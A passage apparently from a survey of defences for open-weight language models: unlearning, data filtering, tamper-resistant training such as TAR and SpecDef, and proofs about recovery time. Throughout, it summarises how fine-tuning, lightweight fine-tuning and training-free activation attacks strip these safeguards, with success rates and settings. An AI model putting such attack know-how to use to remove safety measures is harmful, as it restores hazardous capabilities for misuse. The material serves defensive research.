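They begin with a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, and let Y be the answer. Let θ be the weights after the original training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if

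I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one thing gives no help in predicting the other. If history had gone differently and the answer were 1949, the unlearned weights should look no different, apart from the ordinary randomness of training.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so the test looks for evidence that it is above zero:

1. Collect facts that do not help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
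2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four-fifths of the facts.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

The retraining data does not contain the answers to the test questions. If the model then answers them correctly, the answers must still have been in its weights, and the retraining only undid a general tendency to withhold them.

Deeb and Roger used RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers to make Llama 3 8B unlearn three sets of facts from its original training: dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They then calculated a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. The rate was at least 88% for every method when unlearning reduced accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5%. Even when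 they applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on other subjects fell to 25%, retraining brought back most of the dates.

The researchers also invented people with random birthdays so that the facts would be independent. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31.2% on the test questions after retraining on the other birthdays, so retraining alone reveals very little about the answers. Gradient difference and training on wrong answers did much better here, with recovery rates below 35%, which is not far from guessing. But the model had learned these birthdays through fine-tuning shortly before, and such knowledge may be more superficial. A developer who tests unlearning on newly taught facts could therefore greatly overestimate how well it works.

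The retraining test can show that knowledge is still present but can't prove that it is gone. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not uncover the rest. The test also needs facts that are independent of each other, so it can't measure whether a model has lost a skill such as programming, where practice on one problem helps with the next.

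### How quickly the knowledge returns

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares recovery times, the number of training steps needed to restore a suppressed capability to a set level. Most of the tests used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the level was 60% on the WMDP biology questions. The paper covers RMU and other unlearning methods, representation rerouting, and RepNoise and TAR, which are meant to resist retraining. The table gives average results at one of the paper's five training settings.

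| | Accuracy before | Steps | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.2% | 20 | 62.9% |
| ELM | 20.4% | 23 | 62.1% |
| Representation rerouting | 25.1% | 23 | 61.0% |
| RMU | 25.9% | 30 | 63.4% |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 30 | 62.7% |
| NPO | 28.2% | 40 | 61.6% |
| SimNPO | 33.7% | 40 | 62.9% |
| NPO-SAM | 27.5% | 43 | 62.6% |
| TAR | 29.0% | 66 | 63.8% |
| Gradient difference | 22.7% | 70 | 61.6% |
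| Deep Ignorance (filtered data) | 40.8% | 510, level not reached | 47.6% |
| SpecDef | 20.4% | 10, model broke down | 19.1% |

The original model needed 20 steps to get from 48% to the target, and the RMU model needed 30 to get there from 26%. RMU therefore added about ten steps to the attack, while the best of the other methods applied after training added about fifty. SpecDef, the researchers' own defence, instead leaves the knowledge in place and is meant to make any further training wreck the model.

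These figures don't by themselves prove that the knowledge was hidden. Every model that passed 60% finished well above the original's 48%, so those models must have learned something new during retraining, whether biology or how to handle the test. Deeb and Roger left the facts they tested out of their retraining, so their results make hiding the more likely explanation for most of the recovery.

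Recovery time also depends heavily on how the attacker trains. At the slowest of the five settings, seven of the nine methods applied after training had not reached 60% after 510 steps, and TAR had reached only 31%. A developer who tested only that setting would have concluded that most of the methods worked. Newer methods have improved on these results but do not prevent recovery. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports lower accuracy on biology, cybersecurity and historical dates after retraining when unlearning also targets less prominent components of the activations, but some of the knowledge still returns.

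### Copying the behaviour into a new model

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) gives direct evidence that a model can behave as if it had never learned something and still retain it. The researchers trained one small model on English and Korean and another, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's next-token probabilities in both languages until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. No practical unlearning method could be expected to match an oracle this closely, since a developer normally has no oracle to copy. Yet when the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

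They also trained a third model, which started from random weights, to copy the oracle in the same way. It learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. The two copies had nearly the same outputs, so the difference in learning speed must have come from the old weights. They got the same result in an arithmetic experiment with models that were supposed to lack multiplication and division.

Distillation, which trains one model to copy another's outputs, may offer a practical way to make unlearning harder to reverse. A developer first applies ordinary unlearning and then distils the result into a model with random weights. The new model learns the unlearned model's behaviour without the abilities that retraining could bring back. In the tests, models made this way resisted retraining far better than the unlearned models they copied, and some were nearly as resistant as a model trained only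 on filtered data. The result still depends on how well the initial unlearning works. On arithmetic, RMU left more of the unwanted ability and did more damage to other abilities than another method did, and the model distilled from it was less resistant to retraining.

Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old weights only partly before distillation. Each weight θ becomes

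(1 − a)θ + abN

where N is random noise, b sets its size and a sets the extent of the damage. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.1, a weight of 0.8 and a noise value of 0.5 give 0.32 + 0.03 = 0.35. More damage made the knowledge harder to restore but required more training to repair the model. At the strongest settings, the method matched the resistance of a model trained on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computation.

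Those results come from small models built for the experiment. On Gemma 2 2B, an existing open-weight model, the method slowed recovery on the WMDP questions but lowered MMLU accuracy by about 4.9 points, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think this happened because they retrained the model on too little text, only 0.015% of the amount in its original training data. A large developer could retrain on much more, and many already distil their models to make them cheaper to run.

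### Keeping the knowledge out

Filtering the training data avoids having to erase anything. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Their filter searched every document for terms such as "pathogen", taken from papers on hazardous biology. The strictest version removed every document containing at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main training set. A milder version passed some of these documents to a small classifier, which decided whether to keep them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

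The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests. They resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text over 10,000 steps, more than ten times what the safeguards added after training could withstand. The comparison by Rosati and colleagues is less favourable. At another of their settings, the strictly filtered model passed 60% after about 126 steps, which is still four to six times as many steps as most of the unlearned models took.

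Filtering whole documents can miss useful facts that appear in documents about something else. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. On medical text, the largest token-filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

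In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with unlearning. They removed medical documents from the training data, then used some of them for one step of gradient ascent after every 50 steps of ordinary training. The table shows how many tokens of medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

| | 113 million weights | 1.03 billion weights |
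|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Token filtering | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Document filtering with gradient ascent | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

For the larger model, undoing the combination took about twenty times as much retraining as undoing document filtering alone. That was still only 2.09 million tokens, or about 0.01% of the text originally used to train the model. The measure is probably also easier to satisfy than a test of facts, because a model can get better at predicting medical text by picking up its vocabulary and style.

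The combination may work partly by removing medical knowledge that got past the filter. But it may also make the model harder to teach than one that had never seen any medicine, which would hinder training without removing any more knowledge.

Filtering the training data offers the best argument for removal in Deeb and Roger's sense. If no training text depends on a fact, the weights can't depend on it either, and an evaluator can check the text without understanding the network. The evaluator would have to confirm that the filter caught every mention and that nobody could infer the fact from what remained. A list of banned words is short enough to analyse in full, but that would show only which words the filter catches. People can't read hundreds of billions of tokens, so in practice another classifier would have to check them.

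Even perfect filtering of the training data would not stop a model from using information it is given later. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions about hazardous biology when the prompt contained the relevant information. Adding circuit breakers helped, but none of the defences they tested withstood attacks that combined retraining with information in the prompt. A model with a search tool could also find such material, so its provider would still have to check what the tool returns.

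## Does tamper-resistant training survive when others can change the weights?

Retraining brought back most of what unlearning had suppressed, often within a few dozen steps. In tamper-resistant training, the developer prepares a model for such retraining by attacking copies of it before release, as an outsider might, and adjusting the original until the safeguard survives. If this worked against every possible change to the weights, it would meet Anderson's tamper-proof requirement even against attackers who hold the weights, and so have the most access.

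### How TAR works

The best-known method is tampering attack resistance, or TAR, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The developer starts by giving the model an ordinary safeguard. For hazardous knowledge, this is a form of unlearning similar to RMU. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Copy the current weights θ and fine-tune the copy on harmful data for 64 steps. This simulated attack is the inner loop.
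2. Measure how badly the safeguard fails in the attacked copy.
3. Measure how well the model that was not attacked still handles ordinary text.
4. Change θ to improve both measurements, discard the copy and start again. This is the outer loop.

In symbols, training minimises

λ₁ × (average of S(attack(θ))) + λ₂ × R(θ)

where S is the safeguard loss, averaged over several kinds of simulated attack, and R is the retain loss. R adds the usual prediction error on ordinary text to the squared distance between the model's activations and those it had when the outer loop began. For biosecurity, the researchers ran 750 outer steps with λ₁ = 4 and λ₂ = 1.

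The fourth step is difficult because θ affects the attacked copy only through 64 steps of training, and tracing that effect exactly takes too much computation. TAR therefore treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. Suppose an attack moves one weight from 2.0 to 2.5, where the safeguard loss rises with the weight at a slope of 0.3. TAR applies this slope to the original weight, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the weight falls from 2.0 to 1.97. This assumes that the next attack would again add 0.5, although an attack from a new starting point can change the weight by a different amount.

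The choice of S made a large difference. Earlier work had tried to maximize the attacker's prediction error. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the error rose sharply during the first few steps of the simulated attack but soon fell again. They had more success with entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. With four tokens, probabilities of 25% each give the maximum entropy, 1.39, while 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give 0.17. Training for high entropy on hazardous text eventually blocked the simulated attacks from the first step to the last. To protect refusals, they used a different loss, which is lower when the attacked copy favors a refusal over a harmful answer.

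### The original claims

In 2024, the paper reported that TAR had withstood up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning in a test with 28 attacks. A revised version used 26 attacks for biosecurity and 24 each for chemistry and cybersecurity, and the attacks ran for 500 steps by default. The table shows TAR's accuracy on Llama 3 8B. Random guessing would score 25% on the hazardous questions.

| | Other subjects | Hazardous questions, before attack | Hazardous questions, average after attack |
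|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity, no defence | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Biosecurity, RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| Biosecurity, TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry, RMU | 67.6% | 27.5% | 46.0% |
| Chemistry, TAR | 56.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 66.8% | 29.5% | 42.2% |
| Cybersecurity, TAR | 60.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

These results were far better than any earlier method's, though TAR lowered the model's accuracy on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. TAR was less effective at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model complied with 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama 3 and 84.8% for a version with representation rerouting. Its conversation score on MT-Bench was 6.3, compared with 8.1 for the ordinary model.

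Tamirisa and colleagues also reported that TAR did not consistently resist lightweight fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, or fine-tuning at some learning rates that the simulated attacks had not covered. They expected later work to fix these weaknesses easily.

### Small changes in the test

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran three of the original attacks on the released TAR model with the original code and settings, but ran each attack five times with different random seeds. The original paper had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and that the third brought accuracy on the biology questions back to about 45%. In the new runs, the best result for every attack was above 60%, close to the score of the undefended Llama 3. The original figures were accurate,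 since they fell within the range of the five runs, but they didn't show how much accuracy an attacker could recover by repeating an attack.

Other small changes also reversed the result. Attacks became more reliable when Qi and colleagues replaced the original paper's training software with standard software or slightly varied the training schedule. They suspect TAR works mainly by destabilizing the first few steps of an attacker's training, which would explain why its protection depends so much on ordinary training settings.

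Scores also depended on how the questions were asked and graded. An earlier release of the TAR model scored near 25% on the biology questions in the standard format, but above 45% when evaluators sent the same questions as a chat message and graded the whole answer. The next release fixed this, but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions. Fine-tuning that release on text it was supposed to retain also restored much of its score on the hazardous questions, so the knowledge was probably still in the weights, as in Deeb and Roger's experiments.

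Qi and colleagues also object to reporting an average over attacks. Of the original 28 attacks, 20 used the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings. Only two used lightweight fine-tuning, which largely broke the safeguard. If 26 attacks left accuracy at 25% and two raised it to 65%, the average would be about 28%, which would make the safeguard look almost completely successful, but an attacker would use one of the two attacks that worked.

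They suggest that developers make narrower claims, as makers of burglar-resistant safes do. A TL-15 safe has withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A comparable claim for a model would list the kinds of fine-tuning, the data and the number of steps it is claimed to withstand, and testers would then search for the worst case across everything listed.

### TamperBench

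In *TamperBench*, the largest search of this kind so far, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct that other researchers had defended with methods including TAR, representation rerouting, latent adversarial training and the contrastive method of Simko and colleagues.

Each model faced nine kinds of tampering. Two fine-tuned it on harmless data, to imitate a developer who damages the safeguard by accident. Six used harmful data, and one changed the model's internal representations while it ran. For every combination of model and attack, software tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result.

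The researchers measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for compliance, detail and persuasiveness. They counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this limit, a search for the highest harm score can produce a model that complies with every request but has little general knowledge left. One such search cut the MMLU-Pro score of Qwen3-8B from 59% to 18%.

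Even with the limit, the worst-case harm score was above 0.74 for every model. For undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights, it was between 0.86 and 0.90. The contrastive method reduced the average damage from harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but the average for malicious attacks stayed at 0.85.

TAR lowered the worst case the most, by 0.12. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Eight percentage points of the gap came from ignoring the required answer format, and the rest from wrong answers. The improvement in safety is hard to interpret because StrongREJECT gives a lower score to vague or unconvincing answers, so a less capable model can look safer without refusing more. The 10% limit was also relative to each model's starting score, so an attacker only had to keep the TAR model above about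 0.16 on MMLU-Pro.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves, each to three models. Two cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, yet the average harm score after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70. With four others, the average harm score on two of the models was within 0.04 of the score without a defence. TAR lowered the average harm score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

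The main experiments cover only safeguards that make a model refuse, so they don't show how models trained on filtered data would do. They also cover only fairly small models. In a preliminary test of lightweight fine-tuning on larger models with no added defence, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama 3 70B reached 0.93, both higher than the 8-billion-weight models of the same families.

### Accidents and low-effort attacks

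Several of these defences were designed for weaker attackers, so Hossain and colleagues also tried a mild attack, with at most 64 training steps on data containing 2% harmful examples. They tuned two defences against it. Booster, which trains a model so that a simulated harmful training step makes little progress, cut the harm score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base Llama 3 8B. A version of TAR cut the score from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama 3 8B Instruct. Against full-strength lightweight fine-tuning, the tuned defences all left scores of at least 0.82.

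The result for Qwen3-8B is the best evidence in the study that such training can be useful. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes people who remove safeguards deliberately from those who do so by accident. A company might fine-tune a model for customer service, weaken its refusals without noticing, and then offer it to the public. A few harmful examples in a large dataset could also weaken refusals. A safeguard that survives such accidents prevents harm, even if a determined attacker could remove it quickly.

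The harm a deliberate attacker can do depends on how much the model knows. Dombrowski and colleagues estimate dangerous capability by multiplying a model's accuracy on hazardous questions by the share of dangerous requests it answers. If a model is 70% accurate and answers 5% of such requests, the estimate is 0.035. If removing the safeguard raises that share to 95%, the estimate rises to 0.665. In their tests of models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights, the gap between the estimates with and without the safeguard grew with model size, so the same safeguard failure does more damage in a larger model.

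### Training for longer

An attacker who holds the weights can also keep training. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested six defences, not including TAR, on four models at three learning rates. They fine-tuned each defended model for three passes over 9,000 harmful examples. All 72 runs left the model more harmful than at release, by an average of 0.372 on StrongREJECT. On Llama 3.1 8B at the highest learning rate, all six defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended one.

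Even a small increase in harm makes a model more harmful than at release, and some defences did better than the headline result suggests. VAA kept harm low on one model at every checkpoint. In several other runs, the model became more harmful only while losing general ability, which is partly what some of these defences are designed to do. SEAM, which was not among the six, for example, trains the model so that weight changes that improve harmful answers make ordinary answers worse.

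Still, Zloczower and colleagues found that all fifteen defences they reviewed share a design weakness. Each is designed to resist a limited attacker, such as one who changes the activations by a bounded amount or trains for a few steps. The developer has to choose that limit before release, but the attacker can choose a longer attack after seeing the finished weights.

Developers can respond by simulating longer attacks. TAR makes this expensive because it runs a new attack for every outer step. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents PATCHER, which reuses each attack many times. It fine-tunes a copy on harmful data and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then trains the original on safe answers for several steps, using the loss

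αL(θ + δ) + (1 − α)L(θ)

The first term keeps the model safe after the recorded attack, and the second keeps it safe when there is no attack. The table shows the share of harmful AdvBench requests that Qwen2.5-1.5B answered after attacks with three datasets.

| Attacker's dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | TAR | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 56.0% | 91.2% | 18.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4% | 92.1% | 37.1% |
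| Toxic-DPO | 76.1% | 97.0% | 71.4% |

PATCHER helps substantially on the first two datasets but makes little difference on the third. TAR did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on all three, though the test used a very small model and was run by a competitor.

The paper's own mathematics shows why longer simulations help only up to a point. Let σ be the relative error in the direction that the developer uses to improve the model, compared with the direction that would best protect it from the real attack. If the attacker trains for T steps, the developer simulates T′ steps, and T′ is no larger than T, then for a small learning rate η

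σ ≤ η(M₁T + M₂G(T − T′)) + smaller terms

M₁ and M₂ limit how sharply the harmful and safe losses curve, and G limits how large the harmful gradient is relative to the safe one. Simulating more steps shrinks the second term, which disappears when T′ = T. The first term grows with the length of the real attack, even if the developer guessed that length correctly. The result also assumes that the developer simulated the attack with the attacker's own data and learning rate. It concerns the accuracy of the developer's training. Proving a minimum for the attacker's effort would take a different kind of proof.

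### Attacks without fine-tuning

All these defences are designed to resist fine-tuning, but a person who runs the model may not need to fine-tune it. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that a definition of tamper resistance that covers only fine-tuning is incomplete, because such a person can change the prompt or the activations using far fewer resources.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested TAR and SEAM against two well-known attacks that involve no training. Across several models and three sets of harmful requests, the attacks raised the attack success rate from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, using whichever worked best of either attack alone or both combined.

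| | No defence | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, no attack | 13% | 2% | 5% |
| BeaverTails, best attack | 86% | 73% | 28% |
| AdvBench, no attack | 5% | 0% | 4% |
| AdvBench, best attack | 99% | 96% | 62% |
| HarmBench, no attack | 7% | 1% | 29% |
| HarmBench, best attack | 98% | 93% | 38% |

TAR resisted attacks much better than SEAM, but it already answered 29% of the HarmBench requests without any attack. In a separate set of results in the same paper, one attack on the TAR model had a success rate of 77%, not 33%, so the HarmBench figures are uncertain. TAR also lowered the model's MMLU score from 68% to 47%, a similar kind of loss to the one in TamperBench. Kuo and colleagues counted a request as answered if any of up to 96 variants of an attack worked, which favours the attacker, but ten variants chosen in advance achieved 85% of the full effect on average.

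They propose a defence called abliteration-resistant tuning, or ART, which applies TAR's idea to the stronger of the two attacks. At each step, ART simulates that attack on the current weights and changes them so that the attacked model is worse at producing harmful answers. A developer can use ART alone or combine it with another defence. In an experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, the success rates were:

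| | Fine-tuning attack | Stronger attack without fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

ART gave no protection against fine-tuning, and TAR gave much less protection than ART against the other attack. Combining them improved resistance to both attacks, so developers can extend this kind of protection one attack at a time. But the combined model still failed often. On a small Gemma model, ART alone also raised refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 11%.

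### Raising the cost and preventing the change

Tamirisa and colleagues assumed an attacker with a limited budget, because someone willing to spend a large part of the original training cost could train an unprotected model instead. They therefore claimed only that TAR makes tampering more expensive, and later tests show that tampering costs much less than their first results suggested.

Retraining a small model costs little. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that the 10,000 steps of retraining in *Deep Ignorance* cost about $200, or two cents a step. At that rate, the 5,000 steps in TAR's original claim would have cost about $100. Each step costs more on a larger model, but the essay notes that nobody has properly measured how the number of steps changes with model size. To compare costs, testers need to know how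 harmful a model becomes throughout an attack, not just at the end. *TamperTest* measures this by monitoring both safety and general ability during the whole fine-tuning run.

A price per attack also understates the risk, because only the first attacker has to pay it. Someone who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model can publish the result for others to download for free. A higher price still reduces the number of people who could make the first attack and may delay them, which could matter to a developer deciding whether to release a model.

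Anderson's requirement concerns what the constrained party can do with any amount of effort. An extension under software fault isolation cannot rewrite its checks, but the holder of an open-weight model can set any weight to any value. Tamper-resistant training does not remove that ability and only makes some ways of producing a harmful model take more work. Qi and colleagues note that a defence could increase the average effort an attack requires without improving worst-case security at all.

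A provider that sells fine-tuning but keeps the weights is in a better position, because it can enforce the limits that a defence assumes. It could stop every job after 64 steps and reject datasets with more than a few harmful examples. Booster's result on Qwen3-8B suggests that a tuned defence might then hold fairly well, although Hossain and colleagues did not test customers who design their data to pass the provider's inspection. The step limit would be tamperproof against the customer because it would run in the provider's software.

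## Can resistance to retraining be proved?

Each time testers tried a wider range of attacks on TAR, some worked. A proof could cover untried attacks, but it needs exact definitions of an attack and of success. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) provides both.

### Recovery time and certificates

Let θ be the released weights and ℓ(θ) the model's average loss on the attacker's data, which is low when the model does the target task well. An attack A specifies which weights the attacker trains, with what algorithm and at what learning rate. If θₜ stands for the weights after t training steps, the recovery time is

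τ(θ; A) = the first t at which ℓ(θₜ) ≤ ε

If the attack involves chance, such as a random order of examples, ℓ(θₜ) is the average loss over the possible runs. Suppose the loss is 2.1 at release and 1.3, 0.7 and 0.4 after each of the next three steps. With ε = 0.5, the recovery time is 3. If the loss never falls to ε, the recovery time is infinite.

A certificate is a number B, calculated from some property of the released model, such that

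B ≤ τ(θ; A) for every attack A in a stated family

A certificate of 1,000 means no attack in the family succeeds before step 1,000. Testing can't establish this, because an untested attack may succeed sooner.

The certificate's strength depends on how wide a family of attacks it covers. Someone who has the weights can set them to any values in a single step, so if the family included every possible change, B could never exceed 1. Any useful certificate therefore has to exclude some attacks.

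Recovery time also doesn't measure the resources needed for each step or for any preparation before training starts. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, from Apple, describes a defence that makes each training step use far more memory and computation than running the model. It reports that the defence withstood attackers who knew exactly how it worked, but this evidence is experimental. A certificate that counts steps would not capture the defence's benefit.

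One way to prove a lower bound on the number of steps an attack needs is to limit how much progress it can make in each step. If no attack in the family can reduce the loss by more than 0.01 per step, getting from 2.0 to 0.5 takes at least 150 steps. This is hard because the limit has to hold at all the weights an attack might pass through, and nobody knows in advance which those are.

### Curvature and training speed

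Fine-tuning calculates the slope of the loss and moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss, by the slope times the learning rate. Curvature is how quickly the slope changes as the weights move. The constant L limits the curvature, so between two sets of weights a distance d apart, the slope changes by at most Ld. When L is large, the slope is accurate only very close to where the algorithm measured it, so a large step overshoots. The standard safe learning rate is 1/L.

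In a February 2026 analysis of convergence rates, Rosati and colleagues considered three ways to slow an attacker's training. The first is to leave the model at a point where the loss is high but the slope is zero, so that training stays there. Such points are rare in deep networks and hard to find, and the randomness in ordinary training can carry a model out of them. The second is to move the weights further from any good solution to the harmful task. But a pretrained model's weights already lie close to good solutions for most tasks, and methods designed to increase the distance haven't worked. The third is to raise L.

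The basic bound for gradient descent is that the slope falls to ε or below at some point within

k = (L × d / ε)²

steps, where d is the distance from the released weights to a solution. With L = 10, d = 2 and ε = 0.5, k is 1,600. With L = 100 it is 160,000, so a tenfold increase in L makes the bound a hundred times larger. The effect is weaker if the loss is shaped like a bowl and the attacker uses the best method of this kind. The number of steps is then about √(2Ld²/ε), where ε now measures the remaining loss, and it takes a hundredfold increase in L to make it ten times larger.

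However, a certificate needs a number of steps within which no attack can succeed, and these formulas only give a number that is always enough for an attack to succeed. Raising L increases that number, but a particular attack on a particular model might still succeed much earlier. Rosati and colleagues describe their defence as provably slowing training, but their proof shows only that it raises the curvature. The evidence that real attacks then fail comes from experiments.

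### How SpecDef raises curvature

The defence, SpecDef (short for spectral deformation), relies on the fact that different weights can produce the same outputs. For example, a model with two weights, a and b, might turn an input x into abx. With a = 2 and b = 1, it doubles every input. It still does if the developer changes the weights to a = 2,000 and b = 0.001.

Suppose an attacker wants the model to triple its input and trains it on x = 1 with the loss ½(ab − 3)² and a learning rate of 0.1.

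| | Original weights | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Output before training | 2 | 2 |
| a after one step | 2.1 | 2,000.0001 |
| b after one step | 1.2 | 200.001 |
| Output after one step | 2.52 | about 400,000 |

The original model has moved towards 3, and the changed one has broken down. A learning rate about a million times smaller would avoid the jump. But in a model with billions of other weights, that rate would barely move most of them.

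In a real model, a layer's weights form a matrix that stretches activations by different amounts in different directions, and the matrix's singular values measure those amounts. SpecDef multiplies some of the largest singular values in a few layers by a factor α. Next to each of these layers, it inserts a new one that shrinks the same directions by the same factor. Rosati and colleagues prove that the model's highest curvature is at least a layer's largest singular value times some terms that depend on the rest of the network. Unless those terms are zero, the developer can make the curvature as high as they like by increasing α. SpecDef needs no training, and applying it to ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, took under 15 seconds.

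Many language models learn nothing at learning rates below about 10⁻⁶, because the updates are too small to have any effect. The developer therefore tests values of α to find one large enough that training breaks down at every higher rate, which leaves the attacker no rate that works.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers changed the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. With α = 10,000, every attempt to restore the model's knowledge of hazardous biology broke down within about 13 steps on average, at all five learning rates tested. Fine-tuning for harmful answers was harder to stop, requiring α = 1,000,000 for every run to break down at every rate. The change lowered the model's scores on four general benchmarks by at most one percentage point, even when α was a billion. Three training algorithms that adapt to curvature also failed once α was high enough. Muon,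 the most successful, broke down at α = 100,000.

If α is too small, SpecDef can help the attacker. Larger curvature often comes with larger slopes, which can speed up training as long as it stays stable. On GPT-OSS-20B at the lowest learning rate tested, ordinary training took 580 steps to reach the target score. With α = 1,000, training stopped after 16 steps on average with a score above the target, although in at least one run the model's general command of language had broken down. With α = 10,000, every run broke down.

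SpecDef resists harmless training as well as harmful training. In an earlier workshop paper, *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues presented locking a model against training on any task as the method's purpose. But many users download open-weight models mainly to adapt them.

### What an informed attacker can undo

The February paper also proves a limit on its own approach. Under standard assumptions about neural networks, a developer can raise curvature without bound only by changing the weight matrices. An attacker who knows enough about the defence can restore fast training after any such change, though doing so increases the model's size linearly.

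Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to all the layers of SmolLM2, a model with 360 million weights, and measured how much larger a model the attacker then needed. The attacker needed a model about four times as large when α was 100,000 and about ten times as large when α was 10 million, so raising α a hundredfold made the attacker's model only about two and a half times larger. The layers that the defender inserted had already more than doubled the model's size.

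SpecDef may still help against accidental damage to safeguards, since a company that fine-tuned a protected model would notice that the result was broken. The researchers conclude that their theorem rules out convergence-rate control as a way to guarantee security against deliberate attackers. A tenfold increase in size might deter a hobbyist working with a large model, but not a well-funded group.

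### Zero information and fast recovery

Unlearning and data filtering instead aim to leave the attacker nothing to recover. Deeb and Roger defined complete removal as zero mutual information between the weights and the facts. A model meeting this standard would presumably have to spend a long time learning the facts from scratch.

Rosati and colleagues showed in October 2026 that it need not. One of their examples is another model that multiplies its input by two weights, a and b. The input x is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the harmful task is to repeat it. Consider two released versions:

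- Version one has a = 0 and b = 1.
- Version two has a = 0 and b = 0.

Both versions output 0 for every input, so the mutual information between the output and the right answer is zero. The attacker trains each version with a learning rate of 1. In version one, the slope with respect to a is −1, so a becomes 1 after a single step and the model does the task perfectly. In version two, both slopes are zero, so training never changes anything.

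One version recovers in one step, and the other never recovers. The information is the same in both, so a certificate based only on information must guarantee the same minimum recovery time for both, and that minimum can't exceed one step. Any model that fails the task at release already needs at least one step, so the certificate adds no guarantee. The proof covers two measures of information: how much the weights depend on the removed data, and how much information the model's internal representation contains about the right answers.

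Version two isn't secure either, since anyone holding the weights could set a and b to 1 by hand. It resists gradient descent only.

Information at release describes what the model reveals before its weights change. Training speed depends on how the outputs respond when the weights change, which can differ greatly between two models with identical outputs. Version one also has an input that already contains everything the task requires. A filtered language model is similar, because it still contains a great deal of general biology knowledge that can help it learn the missing part.

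In a small experiment, the researchers trained BERT-Tiny, an early kind of language model, to sort news stories into four categories and then made it unlearn two of them. The unlearned model took about 252 steps to recover the two categories. A copy of BERT-Tiny that had received neither the sorting training nor the unlearning took only 75 steps to learn them, and a model that started from random weights took more than 1,000. The copy's general knowledge of language evidently made up for most of the training it lacked, but it was also far worse at the other two categories, so the comparison isn't exact. Changing the weights of one unlearned model without changing its outputs cut its recovery time from 280 steps to 25.

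### A worked case with one weight

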